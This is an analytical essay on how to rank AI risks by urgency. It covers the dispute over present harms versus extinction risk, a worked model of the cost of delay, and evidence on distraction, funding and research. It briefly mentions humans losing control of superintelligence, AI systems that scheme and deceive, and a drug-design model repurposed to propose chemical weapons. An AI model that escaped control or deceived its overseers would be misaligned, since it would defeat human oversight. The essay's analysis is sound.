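# Ranking AI risks by urgency: what surveys can show and what needs a moral argument

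## The dispute over which AI harms come first

The people who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems disagree about which of the systems' harms to deal with first. Some would deal first with harms that AI already causes, such as fraud, biased decisions and loss of privacy. Others would begin with catastrophes that more capable systems might cause, including human extinction. Researchers had argued over this for years, but the dispute took its present public form in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.

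On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement with a long list of signatories. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement compares extinction from AI with other threats to whole societies, not with other harms from AI, so a person could sign it and still want regulators to spend most of their time on fraud. In the press release, the Center also called it crucial to address the damage that AI already does.

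The editors of the journal *Nature* answered in June 2023 with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In their closing lines they dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk and asked for "serious discussion about actual risks". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the title and those closing lines in a reply to the editorial. Price, a philosopher, holds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before people take it seriously.

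*Nature*'s editors joined an argument already under way. A fortnight before the extinction statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) had written that the risks of AI were "real and here now". The day after the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a narrower objection in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*. They granted that extinction would be very bad, but argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that urgency depends on how much is lost by acting later instead of now. If the signatories really thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they argued, the company heads among them ought to have been shutting down their data centres.

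### Who holds each position now

In September 2026 the dispute reached a much larger public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He was publicly backed by Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that works on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, a system far better than humans at almost every mental task. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views by the next day, and also collected older estimates. Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Elon Musk had put it as high as 20%.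 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a broader outcome than extinction. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" at about 50%.

These estimates are personal judgements, and they don't by themselves show which risks should come first. Someone could think extinction is 10% likely and also think that nobody can do anything useful about it this year. Several of the people involved have nevertheless acted on their estimates. Coxon resigned from his job, and the next day Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee. Christiano wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment.

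The other side has prominent supporters too. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 for work on the harms of AI, called the extinction claims overblown in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She objected that company heads market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who accepts that AI carries many real risks, argues that constant talk of the end of the world has made them worse. In November Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, separated real safety concerns from what the institute's *Press Archives* call "unsubstantiated extinction claims".

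These camps do not follow party lines. In Jacobin, Branko Marcetic put the damage AI is already doing in health care and war ahead of any future catastrophe (*AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here*, 2026). Ten days earlier, in another magazine of the American left, Futrelle had concluded, "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively" (*Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, 2026).

People put present harms first for different reasons. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, advised policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks. It argued that systems able to threaten humanity were still remote and that there was plenty of time to solve alignment. This argument depends on timing, and one of its supports has weakened. In July 2025 the commentator saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close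 to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. Fourteen months later Axios reported "breathtaking leaps" in AI's autonomy and in its ability to speed up AI research.

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, also want attention on the systems people are already building. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they doubt the forecasts. They also argue on moral grounds that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. Unlike the Brookings argument, this one would not lose most of its force if superintelligence turned out to be two years away.

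Both camps distrust the heads of the AI companies, one for promoting fears of powerful AI and the other for playing them down. Gebru attributes the talk of all-powerful machines to "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets to shape its own rules. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* likewise treats the extinction story as one the industry has imposed. A guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence think tank, wants governments to prevent superintelligence outright and complains that company heads who used to acknowledge the extinction risk now "cloud the issue" in the hope of avoiding regulation. Either charge may be fair, but neither does much to show which harms should come first, since a company can have a selfish reason for repeating something true.

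### Kinds of harm

Four terms recur in the dispute, and they classify harms by different criteria. "Present harm" refers to when a harm happens, "misuse" to who causes it, and "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" to how large it is and whether humanity could recover.

*Present harm* is harm that AI systems in use are already causing. AlgorithmWatch studied how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, behaved around regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland. Müller and Spielkamp report that the safeguards against election misinformation did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. This problem is small compared with extinction, but researchers can observe it without relying on a forecast.

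*Misuse* is harm done by people who use AI for harmful ends, from a single fraud to mass killing. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2022 demonstration in which researchers made a small change to an AI system built to design medicines, so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that may be deadlier than any known agent. Making a weapon from any of these designs would still take much more work.

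*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on a very large scale. Writers set different thresholds, such as a million deaths. The standard example is a pandemic started deliberately with a pathogen designed with the help of AI. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues cited an estimate that 30,000 people already had the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and projected that AI assistants could multiply that number many times over. They pointed to the Black Death, which killed around 200 million people, to illustrate the possible scale.

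*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the usual example, which Christiano fears, people build a superintelligence and permanently lose control of it, and most of them may die. Hendrycks and colleagues also include a permanent dystopian society, which humanity would survive but never recover from. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems are not capable of making humanity lose control. The loss-of-control scenario therefore rests on expectations about later systems.

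An AI harm can be both near-term and catastrophic, though commentators often treat the two words as opposites. A terrorist group that used AI to make a pathogen could kill on a catastrophic scale without waiting for superintelligence or for a machine to escape human control. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos, a model it had already built, because its executives feared misuse of the model's ability to defeat computer security, and supplied it only to selected corporations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft.

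This is why some people fit neither camp. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is less afraid of extinction than of people who use AI "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". That fear is about the near future, but the harm has no obvious upper limit. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people and the easier access to dangerous technology that would follow. He thinks it is a mistake to dismiss existential risk because a rogue machine seems implausible, as many people do.

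### What a ranking decides

Hardly anyone in the dispute wants to ignore a whole class of harms. Brauner and Chan argued for working on present harms and extinction risk together in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). Priorities still matter, because money and working hours are limited.

Research funding is one of the things at stake. Müller and Spielkamp cite a 2023 count of $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had directed to AI safety research focused on alignment. Marcus guesses that the people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars in total. Neither source gives a figure for research on present harms for comparison, so the numbers show how much money can depend on a ranking but not whether the current split is lopsided.

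Regulators and legislators also have to choose which harms to address first. The international AI conferences of 2023 and 2024 focused on safety, but policymakers turned away from existential risk at the Paris summit of 2025, a change that the Brookings commentator welcomed. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing a ban on superintelligence and calling fellow senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. Working on such a ban leaves legislators less time for other questions, such as who pays when a biased system turns down a loan.

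How a company ranks AI harms shapes what its safety staff work on. Some can measure how well a new model breaks into computers, which can inform decisions like the one about Mythos. Others can work on controlling systems that do not exist yet, or on chatbots' errors about local candidates. Few people are trained for all of these tasks, and hiring for one leaves fewer resources for the others.

Individuals make the same choice about their careers. In the summer of 2026, Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He has since founded an institute to bring other mathematicians into the field. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman left because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and was very worried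 that AI could kill everyone.

### Two different questions

Timothy Gowers, also a mathematician, agreed to sit on the new institute's advisory panel, though he was less alarmed than Tsimerman. He writes that his "anxiety of choice" had always been climate change. But he knew that he had thought much less about AI and that very intelligent people disagreed with him, so he tried to work out how worried he should be.

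Gowers could report on a questionnaire which danger he worries about most, and a researcher could add his answer to thousands of others. Which danger he ought to worry about most is a separate question, and he plainly treats it as one, since he already knew what worried him most before he began considering it. The same distinction applies to a whole population. Researchers can answer the descriptive question of what people rank first by asking them, but what ought to come first is a normative question about what there is most reason to do.

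It is easy to confuse what people believe about AI risks with which risks should come first. In its 2023 press release, the Center for AI Safety presented its statement about what "should be" a global priority as affirming public sentiment, and cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. The poll shows what people believe, but not how they rank risks, because a person can believe that AI threatens humanity and still want the government to deal with fraud first. Setting a priority also requires a view about what makes one risk more urgent than another, and there are two competing views.

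On the *preference-based account*, one risk is more urgent than another because people prefer action on it first, provided they are asked in a suitable way and their answers are counted. A good enough survey would then help settle the order of AI risks as well as describe opinion about it.

On the *normative account*, the urgency of an AI risk depends on reasons that hold regardless of what people prefer, such as the size of a harm or the strength of a person's moral claim to protection or help. A survey could record what people believe about those reasons, but the reasons themselves would determine how the risks rank.

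## What it means for one risk to be more urgent than another

When Lazar, Howard and Narayanan objected to the extinction statement, they tied urgency to what people lose by acting later instead of now. More exactly, *urgency* is the estimated harm that a measure against some risk would prevent if it started today, minus the estimated harm that the same measure would prevent if it started after a delay, such as a year.

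A risk is urgent only if people can do something about it. If nothing that anyone could start this year or next would reduce a danger, waiting a year does no harm, however terrible the danger is.

### Three risks of equal size

Suppose three AI risks each carry an expected harm of 1,000 units over the next ten years, where a unit could be a million dollars of losses. Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. Each risk has one countermeasure, and the three countermeasures cost the same.

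Risk A is fraud that costs 100 units every year. Once it starts, the measure halves the fraud, which saves 50 units a year. Starting now saves 500 units over ten years, and starting next year saves 450 over the remaining nine.

Risk B is a catastrophe that would destroy 100,000 units. It has a 1% chance of happening at some point in years six to ten. If the measure begins this year, it halves that chance and so prevents 500 units of expected harm. If it begins next year, it cuts the chance by only a tenth and prevents 100 units.

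Risk C has the same size, probability and dates as B, but its measure works just as well next year.

| Risk | When the harm falls | Prevented if the measure starts now | Prevented if it starts in a year | Cost of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every year | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| B | Years six to ten | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| C | Years six to ten | 500 | 500 | 0 |

Only the fraud is hurting anyone today, and delaying the measure against it would do some harm. Delaying the measure against B would do eight times as much harm, even though B can't hurt anyone for five years. C is just as distant, but delaying the measure against it for a year would do no harm. A distant risk can be the most or the least urgent on a list, so its date alone doesn't determine its urgency.

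The difference matters when a government can start only one measure a year. If it begins with the fraud because the fraud is already happening, then turns to B and then to C, it prevents 500, 100 and 500 units, or 1,100 in all. If it takes B first, then the fraud, then C, it prevents 1,450. (Both sums assume that C's measure still works in the third year.)

Urgency determines which work should come first, even when the later work is worth more. A fourth measure might prevent 10 units if taken now and nothing if taken next year. It would be more urgent than C, because delaying it would lose 10 units and delaying C would lose none. But a government that could only ever carry out one of the two should choose C, which is worth fifty times as much.

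The length of the delay matters too. Suppose C's measure works equally well if it begins in any of the first five years, and not at all after that. Officials could postpone it by a year four times without losing any of the benefit, but a fifth postponement would lose all 500 units. Delay can also increase the benefit. If a year of research would let the measure remove 60% of the risk instead of half, waiting would prevent 600 units instead of 500, a gain of 100.

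All these calculations treat a 1% chance of losing 100,000 units as equal to a certain loss of 1,000, but people disagree about how to value catastrophic outcomes.

### What urgency is not

B and C have the same severity, probability, date and expected harm, so none of those can explain why delay makes things 400 units worse in one case and no worse in the other. In ordinary cases too, a risk's urgency can differ from its severity or probability. A chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date does far less damage than a pandemic would, yet correcting it is very urgent on the eve of the election, because a correction the day after would not help. A company may be certain that its tax chatbot will give customers wrong advice in April and still lose nothing by fixing it in February instead of January.

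Imminence, or how soon a harm will arrive, is the easiest of these to confuse with urgency. Urgency depends on how soon it will be too late to prevent the harm. If a harm is due tomorrow and nobody can stop it, preventing it isn't urgent, though people may urgently need help with the damage.

Tractability is how much a given effort would reduce a risk. The three measures in the example are equally effective if they start now, so the risks are equally tractable today. B is urgent because its tractability is about to fall.

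Urgency is different from neglectedness, which is how little work other people are doing on a problem. Thousands of engineers may already be patching a flaw that an AI system has found in widely used software, but the work is still urgent because every hour of delay helps attackers. Another problem may be able to wait a year even though nobody is working on it.

Effective altruists, who try to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, often rank causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In *Urgency in the ITN framework*, a discussion on the movement's online forum, one participant asked why that list leaves out urgency. If two events could each extinguish humanity, the participant asked, shouldn't the one likely to come sooner get more resources? One person replied that urgency was part of importance. Another put it under tractability, because campaigners can stop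 a new industry such as octopus farming more easily now than after five or ten years of growth. A third put it under neglectedness, because other people will have time to take up a problem that can wait.

Each reply makes a valid point, but the three factors normally describe a problem at one moment, and how much we lose by delaying depends on how those factors change over time. The earlier of the two extinction events should take priority only if we will also lose the chance to prevent it sooner.

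Moral philosophers also use "urgent" in a sense associated with T. M. Scanlon, in which an urgent claim is one where the person has a strong moral claim to help. Someone who will go blind in ten years without an operation has a strong claim to it, even though the operation would work equally well next year. Someone who has until Friday to collect a small refund has a weak claim, but would lose the whole refund by missing the deadline.

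### A 2026 scheme for setting priorities

Officials rarely have figures as neat as those for A, B and C, so they look for signs of urgency that they can observe. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes three: how much harm is already occurring, how fast it can spread, and how long effective intervention will remain possible. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and the contributors include Chinese technology companies, universities and safety groups from several countries. They judge a risk's potential consequences separately from its urgency, by their reach, their duration and whether anyone could reverse them. Combining the two judgements gives four situations, each with its own response.

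| | Consequences limited and easy to correct | Consequences wide or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **High urgency** | Respond fast: share reports of incidents, contain the spread, warn people and help them get redress | Put safeguards in place before release: test for dangerous capabilities, keep the means to take over or roll back, postpone release if necessary |
| **Lower urgency** | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

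Impersonation fraud needs a fast response. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which criminals use AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials and try to get money or access to accounts. Advances that could lead towards superintelligence need safeguards before release. This classification applies to situations, not whole classes of harm, so two cases of misuse can fall into different categories, and a case can change category as AI spreads or safeguards improve.

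The contributors compare risks by judgement and set no numerical thresholds. In the worked example, risk C shows none of the three signs, so it can wait under this scheme too. The fraud in A is already occurring, but it isn't spreading, and the measure against it will work in any year. B does no harm yet and isn't spreading, but its window is about to close. The scheme gives the signs no weights, so it can't settle whether A or B is more urgent. An official who cared most about harm already occurring would start with A and lose the 350 units that separate the two orders of work.

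Harm that is already occurring makes delay worse only if action would reduce that harm. If no measure had any effect on the fraud, it would cause 100 units of harm a year whether we acted now or later.

Likewise, rapid spread is a reason to act soon when early action would stop the spread. Suppose fraud costs 100 units this year and doubles every year. If a measure halves whatever fraud there is, delaying it by a year costs 50 units, the saving missed in the first year. If the measure instead stops fraud from growing, acting now holds the cost at 100 units a year over a ten-year period. Acting next year holds it at 200 for the remaining nine years, so the delay costs 900 units.

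The third sign, the window for intervention, comes closest to showing how much is lost by waiting, but the window's length alone doesn't show this. If the window for a measure worth 10 units closes tomorrow, missing it loses 10 units.

The box for long-term monitoring raises a further difficulty. The contributors put harms there that build up gradually, such as those in employment and education. One of their examples is an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. An AI tutor that could give answers directly improved the students' practice results, but once they lost access to it, they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI. If schools everywhere had such tutors, officials might have many years to change the rules, but each year of monitoring would send another group of students out of school having learned less. Slow harms of this kind resemble the fraud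 in A, because delay does damage even while there is still time to act.

In 2019 the climate scientists Lenton, Rockström and colleagues put a similar idea into a formula. *Climate Tipping Points* defines urgency as the time people need to react divided by the time left to avoid a bad outcome, and multiplies it by risk (probability times damage) to measure how serious an emergency is. Suppose the measures against B and C each take six months to set up, and B's window closes in one year and C's in five. B's urgency is then 0.5 and C's is 0.1, the same order as before. The formula doesn't suit the fraud, which has no single deadline. It also gives a different result from measuring the harm done by delay when it is already too late to act. The ratio is then above 1 and rising, but further delay does no more harm because nothing can still be saved.

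### Why a window can close early

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of the three co-leads of the World Internet Conference's report, had earlier given a reason why people might need to act long before a harm arrives. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that the research directions, policies and collaborations people develop now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. They called it a mistake to see immediate and distant concerns as disconnected.

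The mechanism is path dependence, in which past decisions constrain later ones. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which deals with AI's environmental risks, distinguishes it from lock-in. Path dependence can make one future choice more expensive than another, while lock-in makes the alternatives unavailable. Suppose a government wants every large AI data centre to have a switch that lets inspectors halt the training of a model. Builders can add one cheaply while the centre is being designed. After it opens, the owners have to alter a running building and break promises to customers, and they will probably lobby against the rule. In the worked example, a year's delay reduces the share of the risk that B's measure removes from half to a tenth, which is path dependence. With full lock-in, the measure would remove nothing next year, and the loss from a year's delay would be 500 units instead of 400.

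Ways of thinking about AI policy can become harder to change over time. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) described a "closing window of opportunity" in the field. Because it was new, people could still choose how to frame its problems and which policy instruments to use, but they expected that freedom to shrink as public perceptions and interests settled. They also pointed out that surveillance, automation and other present problems affect how vulnerable a society will be to more advanced AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in later models.

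However, windows sometimes reopen. In arms control, one of Stix and Maas's own historical cases, the Baruch Plan of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control failed, but scientists later helped lay the groundwork for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. AI policy reversed direction faster, between the Paris summit of 2025 and Senator Sanders's proposed ban the next year. Many effects of early choices also fade. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* uses that phrase only for effects that could easily not have happened, that should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how valuable the future is likely to be. Few policy decisions would meet that definition, though a decision can be urgent without meeting it.

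One argument for waiting until things are clearer, which Stix and Maas describe, is that future AI may differ so much from today's that present research and rules will be irrelevant. They reply that such work may stay useful for longer than its critics assume. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* presents the trade-off between acting early and waiting as an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, because a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and often too late to change once they are plain. A year's delay can therefore make a measure better targeted but less able to change the outcome, and the net harm of delay is the loss in influence minus the gain from better targeting.

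Hendrycks and colleagues favor acting early, warning that it may be too late if people wait for more advanced systems. Path dependence makes that warning plausible, but it doesn't tell us how much of its effect a particular measure would lose if delayed by a year. B and C differ only in that quantity.

### "Near-term" and "long-term"

Much of the dispute has used cruder terms. In 2018 Seth Baum described two factions, which GCRI's *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* calls "presentist" and "futurist". Presentists focus on AI that exists or could exist within a few years, and futurists on AI that might equal or exceed human thought. Campaigners still sort risks by date. For example, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) refers to current, short-term, mid-term and long-term risks.

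Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that the two usual labels run together four separate matters:

- **Capabilities:** whether the concern is with present AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society are immediate or lie far in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether people understand the problem fairly well or are speculating.
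- **Extremity:** whether the concern is with impacts of every size or mainly with very large ones.

All four are matters of degree, and they can vary separately. A biased system in use today might deepen inequality for generations, so a present capability can have a long-term impact. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect such cases if they sorted every issue as either near-term or long-term. Even a single work can switch between meanings. A 2017 guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society was already dealing with, but long-term issues by how advanced the AI would have to be.

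The labels have also led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni cited a survey to show that experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence being imminent. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the danger at that time. A survey of arrival dates could not have settled that disagreement, because it measures imminence.

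None of the four matters on the list is the same as urgency. Risks B and C match under every heading, yet one is the most urgent risk in the example and the other is the least. Expected dates still matter somewhat to urgency. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that someone who expects very fast progress in the next few years will find preparation much more urgent than someone who expects progress to be slow enough to leave time to solve today's problems first.

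How fast AI will progress is still in dispute. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work, could easily be more than a decade away. If Ord is right, there may be more time to act on many risks than the most alarmed researchers fear. But a later catastrophe doesn't always mean a later deadline for acting. If the catastrophe in B came in years sixteen to twenty instead of years six to ten, with the same probability, and the measure still lost most of its effect after this year, waiting a year would still lose 400 units.

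## Whether present and catastrophic harms compete for attention and resources

A ranking of AI risks matters only where doing more about one means doing less about another. In the worked example, the order of the measures mattered because the government could start only one a year. If it could have started all three at once, it would have prevented 1,500 units of harm without needing to rank the risks.

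Many people who put present harms first think that talk of extinction is already taking attention away from the harms AI is causing now. *Nature*'s editors shared this view in 2023.

### The distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the distraction argument. Critics had mostly made it in interviews and opinion pieces, so Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt it from press coverage as two premises and a conclusion:

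1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to aim legislation at future systems.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
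3. Therefore it does distract them.

For each of the four effects, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

They accept that investment has soared. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the alarm. They don't test this explanation, and ChatGPT could have started a boom that warnings about all-powerful machines then made bigger.

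They also accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but attribute this to the executives' existing power and resources. They point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down. They add that many academics and campaigners without the executives' financial interests also signed the extinction statement. The signatures are weak evidence about influence, because they don't show whom ministers listen to.

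Two news stories from 2024 give little sign that companies steer public debate towards distant AI risks. In February, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. In July, newspapers reported that whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about risks. Such agreements would suppress warnings about present and distant harms alike. But two stories can't establish how an industry behaves, and a company can apologise for an embarrassing product while lobbying against rules on bias.

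Their evidence on legislation also consists of a few cases. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that one cause can gain attention without another losing it. They rely on a review that Erich Grunewald published in December 2023. Grunewald found that search interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady and that organisations working on present harms were still raising money. He published it only seven months after the extinction statement, which is less time than many funders need to change their plans, so the review is now mainly useful as a record of that period.

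Swoboda and colleagues concede that talk of catastrophic harms could cause "some" distraction from present ones, but they find little support for the distraction argument. Their judgment is fair given the evidence they had, though the argument could still be correct.

### An experiment with headlines

One version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people take present harms less seriously, is easy to test. Researchers can show some people stories about extinction and compare their answers with those of people who haven't read them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance.

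| | Date | Participants | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability |
| Study 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact |
| Study 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability, likelihood and impact |

Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms such as bias, and another only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between the treatment groups.

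Participants then rated *capability*, meaning how likely AI was to cause each of several possible outcomes or be capable of causing it. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up two things, so they added separate ratings of *likelihood* (whether the outcome would occur within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did).

The existential headlines did change opinions about existential risk. They raised AI's rated capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3, although a ten-point version of the question in Study 3 gave no clear result. The distraction argument concerns their effect on ratings of *immediate* harms:

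| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability (1–10) | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1–10) | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The figures in brackets are adjusted P values. Each is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, corrected for the number of effects tested. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if the value is below 0.05.

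Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 fits the distraction argument. It just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and in Study 3 the rating rose slightly. Study 3 was larger, so its result is more reliable, but it wasn't an exact repeat. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. Participants in Study 2 also rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Existential headlines might still make some readers think present harms matter less, but the three studies give little reason to expect it. Participants in Study 3 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

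These results concern opinions. A participant can raise the ratings of both kinds of harm at once, but a funder with a fixed budget can't spend more on one without spending less on the other. Suppose a foundation spends $8 million a year on present harms and $2 million on catastrophic ones. Its director reads about extinction, becomes more worried about both, and splits the same budget equally. Work on present harms then loses $3 million a year, even though the director considers those harms more serious than before.

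The participants also weren't the people the critics had in mind. Most of the effects in the first premise depend on executives, investors and politicians, who could redirect money or laws without any change in public opinion. None of the three ratings measured which harm people thought somebody should deal with first.

### Money, papers and laws

To find out whether concern about existential risk has drawn resources away from work on present harms, we would need to know what that work would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. No one can observe that, but trends since 2023 make some answers more plausible than others.

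Funders' figures suggest that money for both kinds of work is plentiful by past standards. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has described efforts to reduce the risks of advanced AI as "profoundly underfunded". It committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, according to Manifund, a charitable funding platform. The *ai safety funder bulletin* reports that another funder, Longview, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure.

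On the other side, *AI Ethics Grants* (Almeida, 2026), a post on a grant-search company's website, counts half a billion dollars from ten foundations and concludes that funding for AI ethics, fairness and governance has never been larger. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* announces a much smaller sum. The Fund's grantees campaign against discrimination, biometric surveillance and chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves.

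These totals are hard to compare. Foundations often pay out large pledges over several years, while Coefficient Giving's $351 million is for one year. Almeida also lists $40 million from an Open Philanthropy call for proposals as responsible-AI money, so the categories may overlap. Still, the figures count against the simplest form of the argument, that funding for present harms shrinks as safety funding grows. They don't show whether the ten foundations would have given more or less if nobody had warned of extinction.

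Better figures exist for research. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 (6.4%). Papers on ethics, a category that includes discrimination and privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at roughly 5–7% of the total. The number of accepted papers nearly tripled, so research on present harms grew a little faster than the field, while safety research grew much faster. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, though, the ethics share fell to 4.2% in 2025.

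That fall may reflect some displacement, but studies of catastrophe did not directly replace ethics papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Most dealt with how models work internally, how people can attack them, or how to train them to behave as intended.

Companies' own research has moved further from present harms. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and had largely left the study of bias to the universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters such as misinformation, persuasion,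 and medical or financial uses. Strauss and colleagues mostly blame commercial incentives, because a company has little reason to publish evidence that its product is harming customers. It would have little reason to do so even if nobody feared extinction.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Co-authorship doesn't show who has changed fields, but fields this separate probably compete more for newcomers and funders than for each other's staff.

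The evidence on laws is the thinnest. Silva and Oduro argue that policy has shifted from harms to the public towards catastrophic risks, citing 2025 documents from the governors of California and New York. Swoboda and colleagues' account of California ends with the 2024 veto, so it is out of date. Campaigners on present harms have also had successes. The European AI & Society Fund credits its grantees with winning legal protections against discrimination, social scoring and biometric surveillance.

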